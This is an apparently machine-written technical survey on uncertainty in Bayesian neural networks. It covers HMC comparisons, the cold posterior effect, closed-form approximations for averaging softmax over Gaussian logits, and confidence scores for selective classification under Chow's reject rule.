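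Distance between weights is an unreliable guide to how differently two networks predict. For example, renumbering a network's hidden units reorders its weights without changing the function it computes. Some ensemble methods therefore train their members to differ in their predictions rather than in their weights. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested both kinds of ensemble and found that they often matched or outperformed ordinary training, while mean-field methods did worst.

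Training several copies of a large pretrained network usually takes too much computation, so the main option is to use methods that sample near a single solution, although these don't explore distant ones. Laplace needs no retraining, so it can use a network that someone else trained, and its last-layer version adds little computation to each prediction. IVON, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024 for large networks, works much like Adam, a standard optimiser, and can replace it during training. For language models, researchers often restrict the posterior to a small set of added "adapter" weights.

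### A reference posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to sampling the exact posterior. It treats the negative log-posterior as a landscape in which plausible weights lie in the valleys. Starting from the current weights, it gives an imaginary particle a random push and simulates its path across the landscape in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point using a test that corrects for numerical errors in the simulation. The next sample is the end point if it is accepted, or the current weights again if it is rejected. In the long run the samples follow the true posterior, but every step needs a gradient over the entire training set.

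Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did this for a modern image classifier using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Their network was a version of ResNet-20, a small 20-layer classifier, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They ran three separate chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for 720 in total. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and the whole run used as much computation as over 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

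They then compared methods that need less compute with these samples. "Agreement" in the table is the share of test images for which a method chose the same class as HMC. "Distance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Distance from HMC |
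|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC, basic | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

Stochastic-gradient MCMC (Markov chain Monte Carlo) also moves through the space of weights, but it uses small batches of data and omits the final accept-or-reject test. It therefore needs much less computation, but is slightly biased. The cyclical version repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. Both versions and the ensemble came closer to HMC than mean-field inference did. The ensemble's result is the best evidence for treating ensembles as approximate posteriors, although the ensemble had fifty networks, far more than most people would train.

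Mean-field inference and the ensemble were better calibrated than HMC, whose confidence was on average below its accuracy. A close match to HMC therefore does not imply good calibration. Individual HMC samples, however, could be extremely confident. For some test images, the probability they gave the correct class switched between nearly 1 and nearly 0 along a chain, and only the average was moderate.

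Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within them to check whether separate chains had become stuck in different parts of the posterior. For 91% of the CIFAR-10 test probabilities, the chains looked nearly interchangeable, even though some individual weights had clearly not mixed. So a single long chain can reach networks that predict quite differently without jumping between isolated peaks. No check can prove that the chains reached all the important regions. HMC also lost its advantage on corrupted images.

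### Cold posteriors

If the exact posterior gives the best predictions, sharpening it should make them worse. Researchers do this by raising it to a power:

p_T(θ|D) ∝ [p(D|θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

The ordinary posterior has temperature T = 1. Values below 1 give a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated around the best-fitting weights, and at T = 0 only the point estimate remains. Setting T = 1/5 is equivalent to counting every training example five times and raising the prior to the fifth power. Cooling tends to make the sampled networks more alike, which usually raises the confidence of their average.

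Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that cooling the posterior (setting its temperature T below 1) improved predictions considerably. They used stochastic-gradient MCMC to sample a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, both accuracy and cross-entropy were much better below T = 1/10, and the average still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. The best temperatures for the film reviews were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They also found that earlier researchers who reported good results had cooled their posteriors too, in two cases by accident.

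The prior seemed a more likely cause of the benefit from cooling than poor sampling did. On small networks with artificial data, where T = 1 is best by construction, the sampler's results agreed with those of HMC, and cooling did not help. Networks drawn from the prior tended to predict the same few classes for every image, though changing the prior's variance did not remove the benefit from cooling.

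Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect mostly to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Wenzel and colleagues had already tried a modified CIFAR-10 network without augmentation and concluded, with some hesitation, that cold posteriors still helped. Izmailov and colleagues interpret the same results as showing nearly optimal performance at T = 1.

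Data augmentation cannot explain the cold posterior effect on the film reviews, because that experiment did not use any. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 worked best there with HMC, but they had also reduced the prior variance from 1 to 1/40, so better sampling may not be the only reason. For images, Cheng and colleagues cite Nabarro and colleagues (2022), who found that the effect persisted under a more careful Bayesian treatment of augmentation.

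*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) suggests that common priors assume far too much noise in the labels. People have carefully checked the labels in datasets like CIFAR-10, so a second label for the same image would add little information. Cooling the posterior gives each label more influence and may represent this confidence in the labels better than the original model does.

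More recent work has focused on errors in the approximation. In the linear models of Odgers and colleagues, cooling multiplies the mean-field variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. In the example with two equal inputs, a temperature of about 0.5 would make the variance correct for familiar inputs. But it would also halve the variance in the other direction, which was already fifty times too small. Inputs unlike the training data would need a warmer posterior in that direction. A temperature tuned on ordinary test data may therefore make the classifier overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

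Cooling cannot always repair a mean-field approximation. In very wide networks, the penalty for moving away from the prior can outweigh the data, so that the fitted distribution gives almost the same predictions as the prior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, studied a related adjustment that sharpens the likelihood but not the prior, in linear networks with one hidden layer of M units. They found that no temperature schedule of this kind recovers both the right average prediction and the right variance. The average requires the temperature to fall in proportion to 1/√M, while the variance requires it to fall in proportion to 1/M, which turns the average prediction into the least-squares fit.

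The effect still appears in practice. Mohan and Scaife got their best results with IVON by treating the training set as ten times its actual size. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures also helped Bayesian networks learn to play simple video games, though it cites a proof that temperature does not affect prediction when several conditions hold, including plenty of data.

The broadest recent comparison, by Cheng and colleagues (November 2026), covers seven approximation methods with four families of priors on three image datasets, without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Cooling greatly helped mean-field methods, had mixed effects on Laplace, and made little difference to most ensemble methods. The choice of prior family hardly mattered. Cheng and colleagues tried only simple priors with fixed settings and tuned each method for accuracy, so the prior may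 still partly explain the cold posterior effect. But their results make it unlikely that the effect has a single cause shared by all methods, and they recommend choosing the approximation first and then tuning its temperature on validation data.

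## Computing the average without sampling

If the posterior is Gaussian, two approximations can replace the repeated runs that sampling needs. The first treats the network as a linear function of its weights, so the logits are also Gaussian. The second uses a formula to approximate the average of the softmax over that Gaussian.

### From uncertain weights to uncertain logits

Close to the trained weights θ_MAP, a small change in the weights changes the logits roughly in proportion:

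f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ_MAP(x) + Jᵀ(θ − θ_MAP)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for each weight and a column for each class. Its entries are the rates at which each logit changes with each weight. A linear function of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so if the weights have covariance Σ, the logits z follow

z ~ N(m, V), where m = f_θ_MAP(x) and V = JᵀΣJ

The mean m is the point estimate's logits. The diagonal entry v_cc is the variance of the logit for class c, and the other entries of V describe how the logits vary together. For example, suppose a logit depends on two independent weights with variances of 0.01 and 1, and changes at rates of 2 and 1 as those weights change. Its variance is 2² × 0.01 + 1² × 1 = 1.04, nearly all of it from the second weight, which the training data left uncertain. Because J depends on the input, the same posterior can produce well-determined logits for one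 photograph and very uncertain ones for another.

Kristiadi and colleagues note that the error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the distance from the trained weights. The Jacobian can also be very large, with about 110 million entries per input for ResNet-18 with ten classes. Last-layer Laplace avoids both problems, since the logits are exactly linear in the final layer's weights and the derivatives are the previous layer's outputs, which the network computes anyway.

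For posteriors over all the weights, the linearised network can even predict better than the original network run with sampled weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) cites an explanation by Immer and colleagues. The usual approximation to the Hessian uses only first derivatives of the network, as if it were linear in its weights, so the resulting posterior suits the linearised network better than the original.

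Other methods also find the distribution of a network's outputs without sampling. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) derives an exact expression for one layer of a ReLU network (whose hidden units output max(0, z)) under mean-field posteriors, and reports that its method was the best calibrated of those it tested on CIFAR-100.

### Why the integral has no exact solution

Linearising turns an integral over millions of weights into one over C logits:

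p(y=c|x,D) ≈ ∫ softmax(z)_c N(z; m, V) dz

This integral still has no closed form. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that this is true even with two classes, where the integral is of a sigmoid times a Gaussian in one variable. The exponentials inside softmax are easy to average on their own, since the mean of exp(z) is exp(m + v/2) for a logit z with mean m and variance v. But softmax is a ratio of these exponentials to their sum, so averaging them separately does not give the average of softmax.

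Mucsányi and colleagues tried the ratio of the averages anyway, which amounts to adding half of each logit's variance to its mean before applying softmax. If the variances are equal, the additions cancel and the probabilities match the point estimate's, however uncertain the logits are.

*Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) expresses the average probability of class c as the probability that C − 1 noisy differences, its logit minus each of the others, are all positive. The noise combines a Gaussian with a logistic distribution, and there is no standard formula for the resulting probability.

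Sampling from N(m, V) is still possible and takes much less computation than sampling whole networks. Researchers have also used approximate formulas for the two-class case since the 1990s and now have several for more classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes sampling from N(m, V) as the only known way to pass Gaussian logits through softmax, which is too strong if approximations count.

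### The two-class formula

With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, a = z_1 − z_2. The probability of the first class is the sigmoid σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), and the gap is Gaussian with mean μ = m_1 − m_2 and variance s² = v_11 + v_22 − 2v_12.

The probit approximation replaces the sigmoid with a similar S-shaped curve that is easy to average, the cumulative distribution function Φ of a standard Gaussian. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, and the slope of Φ(λa) is λ/√(2π), so the two match if λ = √(π/8). Φ(λa) is also the probability that a standard Gaussian variable Z is less than λa, or equivalently that a − Z/λ is positive. If a is Gaussian too, this difference is Gaussian with mean μ and variance s² + 8/π. The average is therefore exactly Φ(μ/√(s² + 8/π)). Changing Φ back into a sigmoid gives

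E[σ(a)] ≈ σ(μ/√(1 + πs²/8))

MacKay used this approximation in 1992 to moderate a network's outputs. The last step is optional because computers can evaluate Φ easily, but Mucsányi and colleagues found that it makes the result more accurate.

Suppose the gap has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The point estimate gives the first class a probability of 0.881, and the formula lowers this to 0.777. Numerical integration gives 0.775. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (Daunizeau, 2017) derives a similar formula by matching the variances of a Gaussian and a logistic distribution. That formula uses 3/π² (0.304) instead of π/8 (0.393) and gives 0.793 in this example. Daunizeau also fitted the constant to simulations and got 0.368, with a relative error below 2% for means from −10 to 10 and variances from 1/16 to 256.

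The formula divides the mean gap by a number that is at least 1, so it can move the probability towards 50% but never past it, which leaves the predicted class unchanged.

### More than two classes

The usual extension applies a similar correction to each logit separately:

p(y=c|x,D) ≈ softmax(m_1κ_1, …, m_Cκ_C)_c, where κ_c = (1 + πv_cc/8)^(−1/2)

For three classes with mean logits (3, 1, 0), the point estimate's probabilities are (0.844, 0.114, 0.042). If every logit has a variance of 4, then κ = 0.624 for each class and the scaled logits are (1.87, 0.62, 0). Softmax turns these into (0.694, 0.199, 0.107), so confidence falls from 84% to 69%. The calculation takes hardly any time, and the formula is simple enough to use in proofs about inputs far from the training data.

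However, the formula uses only the diagonal of V, which does not determine the exact confidence. Suppose every posterior sample adds the same random amount to all three logits. Each logit still has a variance of 4, but softmax ignores a common shift, so every sample gives the same probabilities and the exact confidence remains 0.844. If the logits vary independently instead, numerical integration gives about 0.64. The formula gives 0.694 in both cases.

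Unequal variances can cause a worse error. Suppose the mean logits are (2, 1.5, 0), the first logit has a variance of 9, and the other two have zero variance. The formula shrinks the first logit from 2 to 0.94 and leaves the second at 1.5, so it predicts the second class with 56% confidence. The exact average gives the first class 53% and the second 38%. Averaging can itself change the top class when there are more than two classes, as the earlier cat and dog example showed, but here only the approximation changes it.

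This happens because the formula shrinks logits towards zero, and zero has no special meaning for softmax. Subtracting 2 from all three mean logits gives (0, −0.5, −2) and leaves the exact average unchanged. But the uncertain logit is now zero, so shrinking it has no effect, and the formula predicts the first class with 57% confidence. The two-class formula avoids this because it uses the gap between the logits.

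### Comparing classes in pairs

The mean-field approximation also works with gaps. Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, develop it from an earlier formula by Daunizeau. It begins by rewriting softmax in terms of sigmoids:

softmax(z)_c = 1 / [2 − C + Σ_{j≠c} 1/σ(z_c − z_j)]

This is exact. The approximation then replaces each sigmoid with its average, which the two-class formula provides:

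p(y=c|x,D) ≈ 1 / [1 + Σ_{j≠c} exp(−(m_c − m_j)/√(1 + πs_cj²/8))]

The results may not sum to one, so a final step rescales them. Lu and colleagues give three choices for s_cj², the variance of the gap between the logits of classes c and j. The simplest, v_cc, ignores the uncertainty in class j. The second, v_cc + v_jj, is correct if the logits are independent. The full version, v_cc + v_jj − 2v_cj, is the true variance of the gap, and is zero if the two logits always change by the same amount.

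For mean logits (3, 1, 0) and variances of 4, the methods give these confidences:

| Method | Logits move together | Logits independent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0.844 | 0.64 |
| Multi-class probit formula | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Mean-field, own variance only | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Mean-field, both variances | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| Mean-field, with covariance | 0.844 | 0.624 |

Only the version with covariances gives different results for the two cases, but it needs all C² entries of V, a million for a thousand classes. In Daunizeau's simulations with three logits, its relative error stayed below 2%, while that of a standard second-order Taylor expansion reached 10,000%.

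On the logits (2, 1.5, 0), the simplest version does much better than the probit formula, giving the first class 52% and the second 39%, close to the exact values of 53% and 38%. The two methods are easy to confuse. *laplax* (2025), a software library that offers all three mean-field versions, defines the simplest one by dividing each mean logit by its own factor, which is the probit formula. Lu and colleagues instead use a single factor for all the gaps in the calculation for class c. The two formulas give the same result when the variances are equal.

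Lu and colleagues compare this factor to a temperature, a number that divides all the logits to make a classifier less confident. The factor rises with the uncertainty of the logit, whereas an ordinary temperature is the same for every input. In their experiments, the simplest version worked as well as the others.

None of the versions is reliable when one logit is extremely uncertain. As that logit's variance grows without limit, the formula's probability for its class approaches 1/C before rescaling, or 10% with ten classes. If the other logits are certain, the exact probability approaches 50%, because the uncertain logit is equally likely to be far above or far below the others.

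### The Laplace bridge

The Laplace bridge approximates the whole distribution of the softmax probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. A Dirichlet has one positive parameter α_c for each class, and the average probability of class c is α_c divided by the sum of all the parameters. Parameters of (8, 2) and (80, 20) both give averages of 0.8 and 0.2, but the larger parameters describe much less uncertainty about those probabilities.

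MacKay observed in 1998 that a Dirichlet looks much more like a bell curve when its variables are logits instead of probabilities. One can then fit a Gaussian at its peak, as the Laplace approximation does for weights. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, run this calculation in reverse to get from Gaussian logits to a Dirichlet:

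α_c = (1/v_cc) × [1 − 2/C + (exp(m_c)/C²) Σ_j exp(−m_j)]

They reported that this was around 400 times faster than drawing 1,000 samples from the Gaussian over the logits. It also gave the same accuracy as sampling on rotated images of handwritten digits.

The bridge's averages can still be poor because, when the logits have equal variances, the averages don't depend on how large those variances are. For mean logits (3, 1, 0) with variances of 4, the parameters are (0.87, 0.19, 0.12) and the confidence is 0.736. If the variances are all 0.0001 instead, the parameters are 40,000 times larger and the confidence is still 0.736, although the exact average is now very close to 0.844. Changing the shared variance multiplies every parameter by the same number, which cancels when each parameter is divided by their sum.

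Hobbhahn and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, tested it on CIFAR-100 images, and compared two approximate posteriors. With sampling, average confidence was 71% for one posterior and 56% for the other, while the bridge gave 74% for both.

A Gaussian also fits a Dirichlet badly when the Dirichlet's parameters are small, as they are in the example. In *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference*, Bui (2024) used the same kind of fit to turn class labels into Gaussian training targets and found that it often did worse than fits based on the mean and variance or on variational inference. Mucsányi and colleagues tested a version of the bridge that first rescales the Gaussian. Its calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.593, compared with about 0.010 for sampling from the same posterior and 0.012 for the mean-field approximation.

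### Replacing softmax

Mucsányi and colleagues propose changing the network's output function to one that is easier to average. Their classifier applies a sigmoid to each logit separately and divides by the total:

p(y = c|z) = σ(z_c) / Σ_j σ(z_j)

They also try replacing σ with the normal cumulative distribution function Φ. The average of Φ(z_c) is exactly Φ(m_c/√(1 + v_cc)), while the average of σ(z_c) is estimated with the probit approximation. Dividing each class's average by the sum over all classes gives the predicted probabilities. For example, with the sigmoid, mean logits of (2, −2, −3) give a confidence of 0.841 without uncertainty and 0.685 if each logit has a variance of 4.

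This still replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, which is exact only if the sum in the denominator does not vary. Mucsányi and colleagues prove a bound on the error for the sigmoid version, provided the means and variances stay within a fixed range. One part of the bound comes from the probit approximation and does not grow with the number of classes, while the other part gets smaller as the variance of the sum decreases.

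Replacing the usual cross-entropy with a loss that treats each output as a separate yes/no question, such as "is this a cat?", can also help. This pushes the correct class's sigmoid towards 1 and the others towards 0, so the sigmoids should sum to nearly 1 on inputs the network classifies well.

Their main experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier trained with softmax, and trained it for another 50 passes through the data with each output function. They combined each function with three sources of Gaussian logits: last-layer Laplace; a heteroscedastic classifier (HET), which learns to output the variances directly; and a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), which replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process. They repeated each final run with five random seeds.

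They first compared the formula with sampling on the same Laplace models. The table gives the expected calibration error:

| Method of averaging | Sigmoid | Normal CDF |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 0.0101 | 0.0114 |
| 10 samples | 0.0165 | 0.0112 |
| 100 samples | 0.0153 | 0.0115 |
| 1,000 samples | 0.0153 | 0.0118 |

With the sigmoid, the formula was better calibrated than the average it approximates. Sampling error cannot explain this, since going from 100 to 1,000 samples made no difference. The formula's error probably happened to offset some of the model's miscalibration, so the result does not show that the formula is closer to the exact average. With the normal CDF, the differences were no larger than the variation between seeds.

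A more direct test measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each formula's result and an average over 10,000 samples. On ImageNet, with a small vision transformer in place of the ResNet, the divergence was 0.0057 for the normal CDF and 0.0064 for the sigmoid. It was 0.033 for softmax with the mean-field approximation and 1.79 for softmax with the Laplace bridge. Each formula was compared with the sampled average for its own output function, so these results are good evidence that the new functions are easier to average.

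The second comparison was between the new classifiers and softmax ones, using whichever averaging method worked best for softmax. On ImageNet, the new classifiers were better calibrated with all three sources of Gaussian logits, and at least as accurate. Their confidence was also a better forecast of whether the top class was correct, as measured by a log score. Both new functions beat softmax on this measure with all three sources, on CIFAR-10 as well as ImageNet.

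Some of this improvement comes from the training loss rather than better averaging. Even without a Gaussian over the logits, the sigmoid network had a negative log-likelihood of 0.915 on ImageNet, against 0.937 for softmax and 0.935 for the normal CDF. On CIFAR-100 with last-layer Laplace, the sigmoid did worse than softmax (0.942 against 0.922), and the normal CDF did best at 0.888.

Mucsányi and colleagues also fit a Dirichlet to the new outputs by matching means and variances. For sigmoid Laplace, an uncertainty score from this Dirichlet separated ordinary from slightly corrupted ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 63.9%, a small gain over the 63.2% reached by the best score from sampling.

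The formula saves little computation. Once the Gaussian over the logits is available, drawing 1,000 samples from it added only 6 to 8% to the running time of ResNet-50 and about 10 to 12% to that of a smaller network on small batches. The formula is therefore more attractive on devices with little computing power. The formula also requires training with a new output function, whereas the probit and mean-field formulas work with an existing softmax network.

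The main limitation that Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge is that neither their averaged probabilities nor their Dirichlet distributions represent correlations between classes. These correlations can change the confidence considerably. In the example with mean logits (2, −2, −3), the formula gives 0.685 whatever the correlations, but numerical integration gives 0.78 if the three logits always rise and fall together.

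## Why the largest probability is used as the confidence score

Sampling and the closed formulas both give C probabilities for each input, but deciding whether to trust a prediction requires a single number. The usual choice is the largest probability. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) calls it standard practice to detect out-of-distribution inputs using an ensemble's largest averaged probability. The argument for this choice assumes that the probabilities are correct.

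### The chance that the best guess is wrong

Suppose the reported probabilities are the true ones. A classifier that answers c is then wrong with probability 1 − p(y = c|x), which is smallest for the most probable class. The lowest possible chance of error is

P(error|x) = 1 − max_c p(y = c|x)

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, give the probability of error when choosing the most probable class as one minus that class's probability, for any number of classes. If a photograph has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for cat, dog and rabbit, answering "cat" is wrong 50% of the time, "dog" 70% and "rabbit" 80%.

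A Bayesian classifier has no access to the true probabilities, but the calculation also works with averaged ones. Under the posterior, the probability that answer c is wrong is one minus the averaged probability of c, however much that probability varies between samples. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, call one minus the largest averaged probability the total uncertainty under zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

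Zero-one loss treats all errors as equally bad, which is often unrealistic. Suppose a scan has an 85% chance of being healthy, and the loss is 10 for missing a disease and 1 for a false alarm. Answering "healthy" then has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, while answering "diseased" has an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The less probable answer is better here, so the 85% confidence is a poor guide to the expected loss of acting on it.

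### Chow's rule

Now suppose the classifier may also refuse to answer. An error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a refusal costs d. Answering has an expected cost of one minus the confidence, so the classifier should refuse when

1 − max_c p(y = c|x) > d

Chow's rule is to refuse to classify an input when the confidence is below 1 − d, where d is the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of an error. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes this as the best way to trade errors against refusals. If having a radiologist read a scan costs a fifth as much as an error, d is 0.2 and the software should refuse whenever its confidence is below 80%. With C classes, confidence is never below 1/C, so refusing never reduces the expected cost if d is 1 − 1/C or more.

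*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not on its exact value. With d = 0.2, the decision is the same at 88% and at 96%, because both are above the threshold.

It can be hard to assign a loss to a refusal. A hospital might instead want to automate as many scans as possible while keeping the error rate below 1%, or to automate half its scans with as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three problems have the same kind of solution: choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, and refuse if that loss is above a threshold. The solutions differ only in how the threshold is set, apart from some random choices for inputs exactly at it.

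When all errors are equally serious, answering the inputs with the highest confidence minimizes the expected number of errors for a given number of answers. If a classifier answered an input with 70% confidence and rejected one with 90%, swapping them would keep the number of answers the same and reduce the expected number of errors by 0.2.

### Error against the share answered

Researchers call the share of inputs answered the coverage, and the error rate among them the selective risk. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a curve of risk against coverage. Here is the calculation for five predictions, sorted by confidence:

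| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Error rate among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | yes | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | no | 60% | 33% |
| 0.60 | yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.55 | no | 100% | 40% |

The average of the last column is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is 19.7% here. Lower is better. Ranking both errors last would have given an AURC of 13%, the lowest possible for these predictions. The remaining 6.7 percentage points, the excess AURC, are due to poor ranking.

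With correct probabilities, one could predict the curve without labels, because the expected error rate among answered inputs is the average of one minus their confidence. Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on refusals for two classes, and the same argument works for more. Every input refused at a threshold t has a chance of error above 1 − t, so the share refused cannot exceed the overall error rate divided by 1 − t. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would refuse at most a quarter of its inputs at a threshold of 80%.

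Checking a real classifier's error rate requires labelled data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 that misclassified 7.1% of CIFAR-10 test images, then used 1,000 separate labelled images to choose a threshold that would, with high statistical confidence, keep the error rate among accepted predictions to at most 5%. Using entropy as the score, the classifier answered 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. This error rate was well below 5% because the statistical bound was cautious.

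### Entropy, margin and mutual information

The most common alternative is the entropy of the averaged distribution. It uses all the probabilities, and it equals the expected cross-entropy loss if that distribution is correct. Another alternative is the margin, the largest probability minus the second largest.

With two classes, the margin and the entropy rank inputs exactly as the largest probability does. If the largest probability is p, the margin is 2p − 1, which rises with p, and the entropy falls steadily as p goes from 0.5 to 1. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) approximates the entropy as log 2 − δ²/2, where δ is the margin. This approximation is accurate for small margins, but at a margin of 1 it gives 0.19 instead of zero.

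With more classes, the three scores can disagree:

| Class probabilities | Largest | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.23 |
| (0.4, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The distribution with a 60% favourite is more certain than the tie between two classes when scored by largest probability, but much less certain when scored by entropy. The largest probability gives the right order if the classifier has to name one class, since the best guess is wrong 40% of the time with the favourite and 50% of the time with the tie. Entropy may be more useful if a person will investigate further, because the tie has already ruled out three of the five classes. The margin can also give the wrong order for catching errors, since it is higher for the distribution with a 40% favourite than for the tie, even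 though the best guess is wrong 60% of the time with that favourite.

Entropy depends heavily on how probability is spread among the classes other than the top one. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes is 90% confident and divides the other 10% equally among the remaining 999. The entropy is 1.02, higher than for an even tie between two classes. If a single rival has the whole 10%, the entropy is only 0.33, even though the prediction has the same chance of being right.

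Low entropy does guarantee high confidence. Hellman and Raviv prove that one minus the largest probability is at most half the entropy in bits. One bit is 0.69 in the units used above, so an entropy of 0.14 means the best guess has at most a 10% chance of being wrong.

The mutual information between the label and the weights is the epistemic part of the entropy, introduced earlier. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, interpret a low value as a sign that the data already determine the weights well. But a prediction with low mutual information can still be unreliable. If every sampled network outputs (0.5, 0.5), the mutual information is zero, and either answer is wrong half the time. So mutual information can rank inputs differently from the largest probability even with two classes.

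Hofman and colleagues show that the confidence score should match the loss that matters to the user. To minimize the average loss on the inputs it answers, a classifier should refuse the inputs with the highest expected loss. The largest probability is therefore the right score when the aim is few errors, and entropy is right when the aim is a low cross-entropy loss. They tested this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on a dataset of forest types. Matching the score to the loss worked best, and the choice of score made the most difference when the aim was few errors. On CIFAR-10 the scores gave very similar results, probably because the classifier is usually unsure between only a few classes.

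### Good rankings and misleading numbers

Chow's rule assumes that the confidence is the actual probability that the prediction is correct, but ranking inputs requires only that the confidences be in the right order. Taking the square root of every confidence would turn 64% into 80% and 81% into 90% without changing the order of the inputs. The AUROC and the risk-coverage curve would therefore stay the same, even though the new confidences would be too high if the original ones were correct.

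Hendrycks and Gimpel made the largest softmax probability the standard baseline for deep networks by showing that it ranks errors well. Their AUROC for errors compares correct predictions with wrong ones, rather than familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones:

| Dataset | Error rate | AUROC for errors | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
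| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 82% | 74% |

Errors are rare on CIFAR-10, so even with an AUROC of 93%, most of the predictions flagged as errors can be correct. Averaged over different thresholds, about 43% of the flagged predictions were errors, compared with the 5% expected from flagging at random.

Hendrycks and Gimpel present the high confidence on wrong answers as evidence that softmax probabilities are misleading at face value. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be highly confident when it is wrong. If it gives every prediction 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, its mean confidence on wrong answers is also 95%. The 91% confidence on random noise mentioned earlier is much better evidence, because noise has no correct digit.

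Even perfect calibration does not guarantee the best ranking. Suppose a classifier reports 80% confidence for a large group of photographs, and is always right on the half taken in daylight but right only 60% of the time on the half taken at night. It is calibrated on average, but a score that also used the lighting would catch more errors. According to *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), ranking by the largest probability is optimal if confidence equals the chance of being correct for each individual input, a much stronger condition than calibration on average.

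If the probabilities contain errors, a single threshold may no longer be the best choice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class. This could help if, for example, predictions of "truck" at 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, while predictions of "automobile" at 90% are right 95% of the time.

Dividing all logits by a temperature preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence when there are two classes but can change it when there are more, although *Knowing When to Answer* also states that the ranking is preserved. For example, a temperature of 2 leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) unchanged but lowers the largest probability in (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to 0.38, so the first input now has the higher confidence. Ranking inputs by the gap between their top two logits avoids this, because the temperature divides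 every gap by the same number. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes this gap as a more robust score for miscalibrated classifiers.

### Which score catches the most errors?

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared the largest probability with a wide range of alternatives on six image datasets. The tests included ordinary images, corrupted images and images from new subclasses of the known classes. No alternative beat the largest probability across all the tests, and it was best or close to best everywhere except on images of entirely new classes.

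Their results also allow a direct comparison of scores computed from an averaged distribution. The table gives the AURC for convolutional networks. The last three columns use 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout per image:

| Test images | Single network, largest probability | Dropout, largest probability | Dropout, entropy | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56% | 0.52% | 0.54% | 0.57% |
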